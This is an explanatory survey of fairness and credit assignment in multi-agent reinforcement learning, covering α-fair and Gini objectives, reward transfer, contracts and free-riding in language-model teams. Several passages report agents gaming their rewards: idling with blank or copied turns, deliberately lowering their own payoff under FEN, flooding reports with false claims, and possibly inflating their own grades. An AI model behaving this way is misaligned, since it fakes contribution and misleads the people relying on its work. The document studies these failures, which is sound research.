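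Lowering ρ made rewards and work more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning. Putting very little weight on an agent's own return made them much less equal, as happened with McKee and colleagues' altruists. In the ordinary version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in only six runs out of ten.

It is unclear how well AFP would work in larger teams, because all the Cleanup results come from pairs. In a five-agent test of Commons Harvest, changing ρ made little difference until ρ reached −10. AFP agents also need to know one another's rewards and tend not to punish free-riders, so an agent trained differently could probably exploit them.

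### Paying other agents

Unlike the designs so far, some designs transfer reward from one agent to another. If A and B each gave C 1.67 apples after the (6,6,1) episode, all three would have 4.33 and the total would still be 13.

This makes the division fairer only if the payment is real. If it exists only in the training signal, C may learn to clean but still eats just one apple.

**Gifting** gives each agent an extra action that hands part of its reward to another. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) tests it in games where agents can hunt together or forage alone. Hunting together earns more reward, but hunting is risky because the partner may forage instead. Without gifting, the agents often settled for foraging. When gifting was available, they gave each other reward early in training, which reduced the risk, and then learned to hunt together. Gifting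 needs no central controller, and the giver uses only its own reward. But an agent can also learn to withhold cooperation until it receives a gift. Hunting together rewards both partners, so we can learn little from this result about whether gifts would fairly compensate an agent like C, whose job earns no reward.

An agent that gives reward to others must also decide which agents to give it to. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) bases these gifts on how much another agent's behaviour affects the giver. The giver estimates this by predicting what the other agent can observe and how it would act.

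With **learned incentives**, an agent gives rewards to another agent and learns how they will change the recipient's future behaviour. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) describes this method, known as LIO. In a small two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean, and the other gave it rewards while collecting all the apples. The agent giving rewards needs a model of how the recipient learns, which is hard to get when somebody else built the recipient.

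LIO can also leave an agent unrewarded for its work. In a two-agent Escape Room, the agent that left through the door did not always reward the one that pulled the lever. The researchers suggest that incentives may be unnecessary once the recipient is already likely to cooperate. The agent that leaves then keeps more of its reward, while the other still pulls the lever at a loss because it has learned to do so. Plots of each agent's actions and rewards in individual training runs show where the incentives are missing.

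**Reward transfer** fixes in advance the share of its reward that each agent passes to others. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates the largest share that players can keep before defecting leaves them better off than cooperating. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each can give up 1 point so that the next player gains 3. If everyone divides the transferred share equally between the other two, they can keep 60 per cent of their rewards. A player who cooperates then loses 0.6 × 1 points and gets back 0.2 × 3, which is the same amount. If each player transfers reward only to the one that helps it, everyone can keep 75 per cent. Both figures match the paper's results for its cyclical three-player game.

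The calculation requires the game's payoffs, and at the exact limit a player gains nothing by cooperating, so a small error could end cooperation. It also aims to preserve as much self-interest as possible and does not require equal payoffs. Guo and colleagues looked for a similar minimum by training agents in SocialJax. They varied how much another agent's payoff counted relative to the agent's own, and picked the lowest weight that came within 5 per cent of the best total return. That weight was a quarter in Coop Mining and a half in Cleanup, while Gift Refinement and the open map of Commons Harvest needed full sharing. Because they chose these weights by total return, the minimum for a fair division could be very different.

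**Contracts** are binding agreements, made before agents act, to transfer reward depending on what they do. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) prove that if everyone can observe the full state of the game and the agents have a rich enough choice of contracts, every outcome in which no agent could gain by changing its plan at any stage is socially optimal.

That result does not imply equal shares. Suppose only A can propose a contract, and without one nobody cleans and everyone gets nothing. B and C gain by accepting any positive amount, so A can offer them half an apple each and keep 12. The total is 13, as high as before. Contracts also require somebody to check whether agents did what they agreed to do, which is difficult if cleaning happens out of sight.

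### How the designs compare

The table summarizes these results. Totals from different experiments are not comparable, but those marked with an asterisk all come from Mohamed and colleagues' five-agent Cleanup.

| Design | Output | Equality | Information needed | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial reward | 1,530* | Poorest agent got 0 | Everyone's rewards | Some agents do nearly all the unpaid work |
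| Prosocial, estimates used in the advantage | 1,286* | Poorest agent got 83 | Others' observations and actions | Cleaning stays concentrated; solved none of the twelve-agent Escape Room |
| Social value orientation, fixed weights | 1,405* | Poorest agent got 5 | Everyone's rewards | Splits the team into eaters and cleaners |
| Social value orientation, target angle | 1,939 in Cleanup with varied targets | Gini 0.13, but 0.59 with all altruists | Everyone's rewards | All-altruist groups are very unequal |
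| Inequity aversion | 964* | Poorest agent got 96 | Everyone's rewards | Agents may stop eating or fine one another; others can exploit them |
| Inequity aversion, estimates with look-ahead | 1,353* | Poorest agent got 252 | Others' observations and actions, and a view of the whole map | Collapses with partial views; unequal in Commons Harvest |
| Inequity aversion adjusted for earning range | Higher than without the adjustment | Results reported by type of agent | Running totals of visible agents, plus messages | Can hide low pay caused by doing more work |
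| AFP | 72% above a shared average, with two agents | 0.77 out of 1 for rewards, 0.74 for work | Everyone's rewards | Rarely punishes free-riders; little evidence beyond pairs |
| Gifting | Pairs learned to hunt together | Little evidence where work is unequal | The giver's own reward | Agents may hold out for gifts |
| LIO | Cooperation in small games | Individual results shown for single runs | How recipients learn | Payment can stop while the work continues |
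| Minimal reward transfer | Just enough sharing for cooperation to pay | Not an aim | The game's payoffs | Small errors can remove the incentive |
| Contracts | Socially optimal, in theory | Not guaranteed | Full state of the game and proof of compliance | Whoever proposes the contract may keep most of the gain |

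## Can fairness be written into the team's objective?

Agents in a team can share an objective other than the sum of their payoffs. For example, a designer can choose a welfare function that ranks payoffs of (4,4,4) above (6,6,1) and train all the agents to raise its score. As with the sum, no agent gains by free-riding. Unlike Fair-E, which gave all the pursuers one network, this approach lets agents specialise and scores only the resulting payoffs.

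Giving a neglected member a larger fixed weight in the sum tends to shift the neglect to someone else, so a fair objective needs weights that change as the payoffs change. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a delivery company whose software maximises completed deliveries and underserves some districts. Engineers raise the weight on those districts, and the software starts underserving others. The same thing can happen in the orchard. If C's apples count double, (4,4,4) scores 16, but making B the permanent cleaner gives (6,1,6), which scores 19.

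### Two families of fair objectives

An α-fair objective converts each member's payoff x into

x^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or log x when α = 1,

and adds up the results. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, borrow it from networking, where engineers use it to divide bandwidth among users. The number α controls how much inequality matters. At α = 0 the objective is the plain sum. At α = 1 it is the sum of logarithms, or proportional fairness, which ranks outcomes exactly as Nash welfare does. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches one based on the lowest payoff, which is Rawls's maximin.

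The generalised Gini function sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights and adds the results. Economists first used it to measure income inequality, according to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest payoff gives the minimum. The table uses weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, following *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021).

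| Objective | (4,4,4) | (6,6,1) | (6,6,2) | Value of a small gain to C, compared with the same gain to A, at (6,6,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 12 | 13 | 14 | Equal |
| Sum of logarithms (α = 1) | 4.16 | 3.58 | 4.28 | 6 times |
| α = 2 | −0.75 | −1.33 | −0.83 | 36 times |
| Minimum | 4 | 1 | 2 | A's gain counts for nothing |
| Generalised Gini | 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 4 times |

Every objective except the sum ranks (4,4,4) above (6,6,1). The logarithm ranks (6,6,2) above (4,4,4), but the last three objectives do not. Within the α-fair family, that ranking switches at an α of about 1.3. Somebody still has to decide how much output to give up for equality, by choosing α or the Gini weights.

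### What a small gain is worth

The last column of the table is based on how much the objective rises when one member gains slightly. If a member with payoff x gains a small amount d, log x rises by about d/x. At (6,6,1), that is d/6 for A and d for C, so the same small gain raises the logarithmic objective six times as much when it goes to C. For other values of α, the gain is weighted by 1/x^α, so the ratio is 36 when α = 2.

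The Gini weights depend only on rank. A gain for A would put A above B, where the weight is 1/8, while C's weight is 1/2, so a gain for C counts four times as much as an equal gain for A. That ratio is still 4 at (6,6,5), although C is then only slightly behind. With the logarithm, the ratio falls to 1.2.

During training, every agent learns from the same sum of everyone's advantages, multiplied by these weights. Suppose a team that usually gets (6, 6, 1) apples happens to take turns at cleaning for an episode. A and B each get 2 apples fewer than expected, and C gets 3 more. The plain sum gives an advantage of −1, so training discourages turn-taking. With the logarithm's weights, the advantage is −2/6 − 2/6 + 3 = +2.33, so training encourages all three agents to take turns again.

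At (4,4,4) the weights are equal, so small changes affect a fair objective just as they affect the sum. Suppose C is the only agent that can clean full time, and the weights depend on each agent's average payoff over many episodes. The logarithmic objective is then highest when C does all the cleaning in about 22 per cent of episodes. The averages become (4.44, 4.44, 3.33), which are slightly less equal but have a slightly higher total. At that point, the weighted gain to A and B together from one more such episode (4/4.44 = 0.9) equals the weighted loss to C (3/3.33 = 0.9).

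### Fair on average or fair every time

Suppose A and B play without C, and one of them has to clean. An agent that cleans for a whole episode gets 1 apple while its partner gets 9. If they split the cleaning within the episode, they lose time walking and get 4 each. A designer can average each agent's payoff over episodes and then apply Nash welfare (here the geometric mean), or apply it to each episode and then average the scores.

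| Arrangement | Nash welfare of average payoffs | Average Nash welfare of single episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent always cleans | 3 | 3 |
| They take turns, one episode each | 5 | 3 |
| They split the job in every episode | 4 | 4 |

Taking turns at cleaning is the best arrangement if the objective uses payoffs averaged across episodes. If it scores each episode separately, taking turns is no better than having one agent always clean, and splitting the job within each episode is best.

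Fan and colleagues prefer to score single episodes, because otherwise a policy can count as fair while being unfair every time it runs. Siddique and colleagues argue for scoring average payoffs, but the theorem about their own method concerns the average welfare of single episodes, the quantity they argue against. For welfare functions like these, the average score of single episodes can never exceed the score of the average payoffs, so a high score on the first guarantees at least as high a score on the second. But maximizing the average score of single episodes can still miss the plan with the best average payoffs, as it misses turn-taking here.

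Whether to measure fairness within each episode or across many depends on whether a good episode can make up for a bad one. Wear on two drones evens out if they swap jobs each week. But a patient who gets nine hours of home care one week and one hour the next has still had a week with almost no care.

Fairness in every episode is also harder to compute than fairness in average payoffs. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best average Nash welfare of single episodes, even when the environment is fully known and involves no chance. They show that the problem includes dividing up items that cannot be split, which is already known to be this hard. With average payoffs, a lottery can divide the chance of getting each item, and an efficient method exists.

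An agent that aims to be fair within an episode also needs to track what each individual has received. Siddique and colleagues give the example of an agent that can award one more point to either of two users. The generalised Gini function favours the second user if the totals so far are 10 and 2, and the first if they are 2 and 10. Only the totals differ, so a policy that cannot observe them cannot choose correctly in both cases.

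### Rewarding agents for staying near the average

An early attempt to train for fairness gave each agent its own reward instead of one shared objective. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, called their method the Fair-Efficient Network, or FEN. Apart from a scaling constant, each agent's reward is

team average ÷ (0.1 + |own payoff ÷ team average − 1|).

Each agent's reward rises with the team's average and falls the further the agent is above or below that average. Under (4,4,4), everyone gets 40. Under (6,6,1), A and B get 8.9 and C gets 5.0, so all three get a higher reward when they share equally.

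Each agent has a controller that switches between four policies. One is trained to maximise the agent's own payoff. The other three are trained to behave differently from one another, which gives the controller alternatives when the agent is ahead.

Jiang and Lu tested FEN in a game named after the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer. Each of the game's ten characters grows bigger and faster with every ghost it eats. The inequality measure in the table is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the payoffs divided by their mean.

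| Training reward | Total ghosts eaten | Lowest | Highest | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 791 | 1 | 202 | 0.86 |
| Inequity aversion | 702 | 2 | 152 | 0.80 |
| Team average | 527 | 2 | 126 | 0.86 |
| Team minimum | 18 | 0 | 7 | 2.04 |
| FEN | 830 | 79 | 94 | 0.06 |

The agents trained on the team minimum did worst, even for the poorest member. The lowest payoff was nearly always close to zero, so almost nothing an agent did changed its reward. Adding a little of the team average raised the total to 441, but the ghosts were divided barely more evenly than under the team average alone. The minimum can work when learning does not depend on feedback from individual actions. Gallego's language models, which rewrote whole programs between runs, used it successfully in Cleanup.

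FEN's higher total payoff is less certain than its even division of payoffs among agents. Zimmer and colleagues later almost doubled the performance of agents trained on their own payoffs by making routine improvements to the training, which also helped the other methods.

More seriously, FEN can reward an agent for making itself worse off. Suppose A has 4 apples while B and C have 2 each. A's reward is 4.4. If A throws away two apples, everyone has 2 and A's reward rises to 20, although nobody has gained any apples. Zimmer and colleagues saw signs of this in several tasks, including one where the agents controlled traffic lights. When a few agents performed badly, the average fell, and they think the other agents then did worse on purpose to stay close to it. Jiang and Lu proved that the best possible set of FEN policies is both efficient and equal, but their proof does not show that agents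 will find those policies.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It does not apply to α-fair objectives or to a generalised Gini function with positive weights, because both fall whenever one member loses and nobody gains. The minimum is a borderline case because cutting (6,6,4) to (4,4,4) leaves it unchanged, with no reward or penalty for the waste. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) describes subtracting a separate inequality measure from the total. The objection can apply to that approach if the penalty is large.

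### Training a team on a welfare function

Zimmer and colleagues trained agents directly on a welfare function of the average payoffs to a system's users, who need not correspond one to one with its agents. In their traffic simulation, nine agents each control the lights at one junction, and the payoffs are the waiting times of the drivers at that junction.

The SOTO method gives each agent two networks. The self-oriented network learns to raise the payoff of the agent's own users. The team-oriented network receives the first network's suggested action and the running scores of nearby agents, and learns to raise the welfare function. The self-oriented network makes nearly all the decisions at first, but its share falls to zero halfway through training.

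In the simplest test, four agents share one resource that only one can occupy at a time. An equal division would give each agent a quarter of the time.

| Method | Time the resource is in use | Worst-off agent's share of the time | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 100% | 0% | 1.64 |
| FEN | 93% | 15% | 0.37 |
| Generalised Gini, ordinary network | 91% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Generalised Gini, SOTO | 91% | 20% | 0.12 |
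| α-fair with α = 0.9, SOTO | 94% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Generalised Gini, SOTO, learning only from neighbours | 87% | 2% | 1.07 |

Changing the objective was enough here, since an ordinary network did as well as SOTO. In the harder ghost-eating game, SOTO did better than an ordinary network on both total and equality, and with the generalised Gini objective it also beat FEN on both. In the traffic simulation, SOTO had the lowest waiting times, including against lights on an optimised fixed schedule. Most of the fairness disappeared when agents could get information only from others within one square of them, as the last row of the table shows.

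Xu and colleagues prove that no round of updates in their training method lowers the fair objective. Their agents update one at a time in random order, and each takes account of the changes the earlier ones have just made. A limit on the size of each update keeps the estimates reliable. The weight on each member's advantage is 1/(0.1 + that member's expected return)^α. They also prove that learning settles where no agent could raise the objective by changing its policy alone. The result can still be poor, because some improvements require several agents to change together. If the river needed two cleaners at once and nobody was cleaning, no agent could improve anything by starting alone.

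The proof assumes exact estimates, which the tested versions do not have. In Commons Harvest, agents trained this way collected slightly more apples than agents trained on the total, and divided them more evenly. In Cleanup, the gain in apples was minimal, and the earlier proportional-fairness method from *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* seemed to do better. Larger values of α mostly gave more equal results. The evidence is weak because it consists of learning curves whose shaded bands show recent fluctuations, not variation between repeated runs.

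### Making a trained policy fairer

Retraining is expensive, so Siddique and colleagues tried to make a finished policy fairer without changing it. They train a second network, QFair, to estimate how much each action will add to the generalised Gini score, given the situation and the payoffs so far. When the system runs, it multiplies the original probability of each action by

e^(λ × fairness score)

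and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number λ sets how strongly fairness counts.

Suppose the original policy picks an unfair action 90 per cent of the time and a fair one 10 per cent, with fairness scores of −1 and +1. With λ = 1, the fair action's probability rises to 45 per cent. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it would rise only to about 0.7 per cent. The method can do little to make fair actions common if the original policy almost never takes them.

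The tests used one agent serving several goals, not a team. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted policies kept the two populations more balanced than any other method, including policies trained on the Gini objective from the start. That baseline comes from *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The results below, from a farming game with four crops, were much weaker. A2C and DQN are alternatives to PPO. The inequality score is close to 1 when one crop supplies nearly everything.

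| Method | Total reward | Reward from the poorest crop | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| The same policy, adjusted by QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| PPO trained on the Gini objective | 483 | 52 | 0.28 |
| A2C trained on the Gini objective | 614 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| DQN trained on the Gini objective | 619 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The adjustment raised the total but left the poorest crop with almost nothing, probably because the original policy seldom went near that crop. QFair therefore had few useful actions to promote and little experience to learn from. Training on the fair objective helped the poorest crop only with PPO, and the total fell by 31 per cent. The other two algorithms, trained on the same objective, still neglected at least one crop.

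### Zero payoffs, units and noise

Logarithms only work with positive payoffs. Zimmer and colleagues could not use α-fairness for traffic lights because waiting times count as negative rewards, and a full-time cleaner in Gallego's version of Cleanup also ends up with a negative payoff. Adding a constant to every payoff fixes this but changes how much the worst-off member counts. With payoffs of (6,6,0), adding 0.1 makes a small gain to C count 61 times as much as the same gain to A, while adding 1 makes it count 7 times as much. The generalised Gini function works with negative payoffs without adjustment.

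Payoffs may also be in units that are hard to compare. Fan and colleagues point out that Nash welfare avoids this problem, since multiplying one member's payoffs by ten does not change which outcome is best. (This no longer holds exactly once a constant has been added.) But the same property means that Nash welfare does not account for real differences in need. Suppose the team has twelve apples to divide, and each apple is worth 1 point to A and B but only half a point to C. Maximizing the sum gives C no apples, maximizing Nash welfare gives everyone 4, and maximizing the minimum gives C 6 and the others 3 each, so that all three get 3 points. The equal split is sensible if the half point only reflects how somebody recorded C's payoff, but if C really benefits less from each apple, there is a case for giving C more.

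A fair objective also doesn't show an agent which of its actions helped, and it can make the training signal noisier. At (6,6,1), the logarithm gives C's payoff six times the weight of A's, even in A's own training. Random variation in C's results can then obscure what A needs to learn about its own work. Xu and colleagues found that training often became unstable when α was above 1, because it depended so heavily on the agents that were learning worst.

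SOTO's self-oriented network partly protects against this because it learns only from its own users' results. However, the method's estimates leave out how one agent's actions, such as cleaning the river, affect another agent's users. Zimmer and colleagues accept that this error matters when agents depend on one another. They also combined the generalised Gini objective with COMA, whose critic uses every agent's actions. The results were among the most equal when four agents shared one resource, but the combination performed poorly with ten agents in the ghost-eating game.

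## Do language-model agents free-ride when they share a reward?

Language-model agents trained on one team score can stop contributing, but the best-documented case is a lazy agent rather than a free rider. An agent free-rides only if working would reduce its own payoff. The usual reward for a language-model team depends only on the final result, so it doesn't penalize individual agents for working.

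### One score for every word

Zarov and colleagues followed the usual method, in which a team makes several attempts at the same task and a checker gives each attempt one score, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that any agent wrote in an attempt then receives that attempt's group-relative advantage.

One agent, the Thinker, writes a plan, and another, the Solver, reads it and answers a maths question. They make four attempts.

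| Attempt | Thinker's message | Solver's answer | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A correct plan | Right | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | "Let's think carefully" | Right | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | A correct plan | Wrong, through a slip in arithmetic | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | "Let's think carefully" | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the empty message in attempt 2 as much as the good plan in attempt 1, because the Solver found the answer anyway. In attempt 3, training discourages a good plan because the Solver made a mistake.

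These errors average out over many attempts if the plan helps. If the team succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a plan and 60 per cent with an empty message, and the Thinker writes each half the time, the average score is 0.7. Before any scaling, the plan then has an average advantage of +0.1 and the empty message −0.1. Training favours the plan in the long run, even though it reinforces the empty message in 60 per cent of the attempts that contain one. But if the Solver does equally well without help, both average advantages are zero, and training does not teach the Thinker to write anything useful.

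### A reasoning agent that stopped reasoning

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found an idle agent in teams trained with ReMA, an existing method. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and checks the work, a reasoning agent does the calculations, and the two take turns until they reach an answer. Both agents use the same weights but get different instructions. Only the final answer earns a reward, and every turn gets the same advantage.

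The researchers measure a turn's influence by stopping the model from attending to that turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn change. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent came to do nearly all the work. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank, or copied or summarised what its partner had written.

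Sharing one network did not prevent free-riding, because each role's instructions act as an identity label, so the same weights can produce useful work in one role and little in the other. Training did not help the team either. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter pair scored 75.0 per cent and the trained pair 74.4. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

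Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness to ReMA's training formula, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the dialogue so that long dialogues don't dominate. After a success with an advantage of +1, each turn in a two-turn dialogue gets a weight of 1/2, and each turn in a four-turn dialogue gets 1/4. Early in training, dialogues with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so each turn was reinforced more strongly when they succeeded.

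This explanation is incomplete. After a failure, the weights are −1/2 and −1/4, so training discourages the short dialogue more. Zhang and colleagues state the opposite, but that does not follow from their formula. If short and long dialogues succeed equally often, the effects cancel out on average. The division can speed up a drift towards short dialogues only where they already succeed more often, perhaps because the meta-thinking agent can solve the problem alone.

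Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two terms to the advantage. One rewards influence, averaged over similar turns in different attempts. The other rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and restarting if that makes the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in a wrong one. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

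| Model | One agent, trained alone | Pair, untrained | Pair, ReMA | Pair, Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

A pair trained with the shared advantage did worse than a single trained agent, and a pair trained with the remedy did better. Both changes aimed at idleness, removing the division and adding the influence term, seem to help. On OlympiadBench, the 7B pair scored 52.3 with the full remedy, 47.9 with the division put back and 45.3 without the influence term.

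Only part of the gain comes from reducing idleness. Removing the restart term also lowered the OlympiadBench score, to 50.6. Dr. MAMR is also more stable than ReMA, whose training on the 7B model broke down after about 150 steps. The reasoning agent's influence rose steadily under the new training, but this is weaker evidence of reduced idleness than it seems, because the training rewarded influence directly and a misleading message can also strongly influence the next turn.

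### When working has a cost

The reasoning agent saved nothing for itself by leaving its turns blank. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, put a private cost into the reward, which makes free-riding possible in the strict sense. Three models work on a task one after another, and the last one's output is the team's answer. Under their design, MAC-SPGG, each model's reward is

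share of the final score − own cost − penalty if the final score misses a threshold + γ × (own score ÷ threshold) × final score.

The cost can be the number of tokens a model uses, and γ sets the size of a bonus for contributing. Suppose careful work has a cost of 1 point and raises both the model's own score and the team's from 6 to 8. The model receives a third of the 2 extra points, or 0.67, so without the bonus and the penalty it does better by working less carefully. With a threshold of 8 and γ = 0.2, careful work also raises the bonus from 0.9 to 1.6, which gives the model a net gain of 0.37 even before counting the penalty.

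Liang and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus and penalty, the game has a single equilibrium, in which every model contributes. But the proof holds only if a model's share of an extra point is worth more than the effort of producing it. The example above doesn't meet this condition. When the condition is met, the last model, whose score is the team's score, would work hard even without a bonus.

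The experiments used SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion). Each model had a small controller that chose its generation settings, and training changed only the controllers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the mechanism raised accuracy from 79 to 93 per cent when each model received only the previous model's output, and from 77 to 96 per cent when it received all earlier outputs. Qwen3 alone scored 92 per cent when given a few worked examples, so the team without the mechanism did worse than its best member could alone.

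That comparison turns the whole mechanism on or off, without testing the same controllers when they learn from the final score alone. The gain could therefore come from better settings rather than from removing a reason to free-ride. The researchers also counted tokens only for the team as a whole, which does not show whether any one model had been free-riding.

### Removing an agent and rescoring

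Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained Thinker–Solver pairs like the one in the four attempts above. Their method, CCPO, gives the Thinker a difference reward, which here is the joint score minus the Solver's score without the Thinker's message. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the Thinker gets 1 when only the joint answer is right, 0 when its message makes no difference to the score, and −1 when the Solver is right alone but wrong with the message. The Solver's reward combines the joint score with its solo score, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to check.

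The table shows accuracy on MATH500. For the last column, the researchers took the Thinker away from the pair they had trained with CCPO.

| Model | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO pair without its Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | not reported |

The Thinkers trained with CCPO contributed something, since accuracy fell when they were removed. But for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the CCPO-trained Solver alone did about as well as the pair trained on a shared reward, so part of the improvement came from a better Solver. Li and colleagues did not report the same removal test for pairs trained on a shared reward, which would have shown how much those Thinkers contributed.

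Across the benchmarks in this comparison, CCPO beat shared reward in 13 of 18 cases. Some of its losses were large, such as Qwen2.5-7B's drop from 57.5 under shared reward to 45.0 under CCPO on AMC23, a set of competition problems. With a different training algorithm, Olmo 3 7B scored 84.4 on MATH500 under CCPO and 87.0 under shared reward. Each figure comes from one training run, and AMC23 has only 40 problems, so no single gain or loss is reliable. CCPO also used more computation because it has to score the solo answers.

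It is not obvious why CCPO should help in group-relative training. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting a solo score can make learning less noisy than using the raw team score, but group-relative training already subtracts the average score of the other attempts. If all the attempts at a question have the same solo score, subtracting the average cancels it out. If each attempt has its own solo run, random variation in those runs adds noise. CCPO also reshapes the credits before training uses them, which may account for some of the difference.

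The same researchers tried having the agents grade themselves and each other, and used the grades to move each agent's reward slightly above or below the checker's score. Trained this way, Olmo 3 7B scored 87.0 on MATH500, the same score it got with shared reward. An agent trained with this method could learn to inflate its own grade.

### Sharing credit for findings

Some teams submit a list of findings instead of one answer. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* by He, Cai and colleagues (2026), four or eight copies of Qwen3.5-4B search a shared set of documents for pairs of statements that contradict each other, and the team submits every pair that any member reported. Precision is the share of reported pairs that are real contradictions, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the team found. The team's score, F1, combines precision and recall and is high only when both are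 high.

He and colleagues used the Shapley value to divide the score among members. Suppose, for simplicity, that a real contradiction adds 1 point and a false one subtracts 1. A and B report the same real contradiction, and C reports a false one. The total is 0, so a shared reward gives all three agents 0. Shapley credit gives A and B half a point each and C −1. In the actual training, half of any positive credit also goes to the members whose messages the agent cited, and the team's score is still part of everyone's reward.

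The table shows results, in per cent, on tasks held back from training.

| Training | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 10.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Reward for own success | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Shared team reward | 15.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 15.9 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

Here the shared reward led agents to report more pairs rather than sit idle, and most of the pairs were wrong. F1 scoring encourages some of this. He and colleagues show that adding a claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 10 per cent, a claim with a 6 per cent chance of being true is therefore worth making.

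That can't be the whole explanation, because the eight-agent team's F1 fell from 19.5 to 15.8 even though its members were being trained to raise it. Holding each agent responsible for its own false claims prevented the drop. But with eight agents, Shapley credit improved F1 by only 0.6 points over no training, and each method had only 40 training steps.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose dividing each agent's Shapley credit among its messages. They point out that marking every step of a successful run as valid leaves free-riding unpenalised. Under their rule, a judge labels each message +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it advances its author's overall effect on the team. If an agent has a credit of 0.6 and its messages are labelled +1, +1 and 0, the messages get 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The researchers intend the message credits to add up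 to the agent's credit, but if the same agent had two messages labelled +1 and −1, they would get 0.3 and −0.3, which add up to 0 instead of 0.6. The researchers have not yet tested the proposal in an experiment.

### How much a less noisy signal helps

If the main problem with shared reward is noise, more accurate credit assignment should matter more in larger teams. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) tested this in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, using agents built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Each agent answers a GSM8K problem, a router picks one of the answers, and only that answer gets a score.

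One possible rule is to reward only the agent whose answer the router picks. Suppose the router picks A's answer 80 per cent of the time and B's 20 per cent, and both answers are right. Without A, the router would use B's answer and the team would score just as well, so A's contribution is 0, yet the rule gives A an average reward of 0.8. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains each agent to get picked, and that its bias comes entirely from the reward an agent takes from its competitors. Shared reward has no such bias, but each agent's signal also reflects chance variation in how all the others perform. A contribution signal, like a difference reward, takes the team's score and subtracts an estimate of what the team would have scored without the agent.

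A poor estimate of an agent's contribution can be noisier than the shared reward. The exact contribution was much less noisy than shared reward, but the agents had to learn from estimates because only the chosen answers got scores. One estimate divides by the router's probability of picking each answer. As the router's choices became more predictable, some of these probabilities became tiny, and the estimate became 15 times as noisy as shared reward. A version without that division was about three-quarters as noisy as shared reward.

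With three agents, that improvement did not lead to better learning. Over seven runs, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the less noisy signal and 4.6 with shared reward, a difference that was not statistically significant. All four of the researchers' predictions about training with three agents failed.

A contribution signal tested with nine agents had only 9 per cent of shared reward's noise for one role before training, compared with 41 per cent in a team of three. Each team included identical copies of an agent that learned from different signals but had the same teammates and luck. The copy with the contribution signal beat the copy with shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. It also tolerated larger updates. At one learning rate, 4 of the 10 copies trained on shared reward ended up more than 5 points worse than an untrained agent, while none of those trained on the contribution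 signal did.

The two tests differed in more than team size. In the nine-agent test, the router picked answers at random, and the contribution signal used a different estimate. Random picking also removes the bias from rewarding only the chosen agent. The contribution signal beat this simpler reward rule in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance (p = 0.07). The nine agents also never read one another's answers, so the result is weak evidence about teams in which one agent's message can help or mislead the next.

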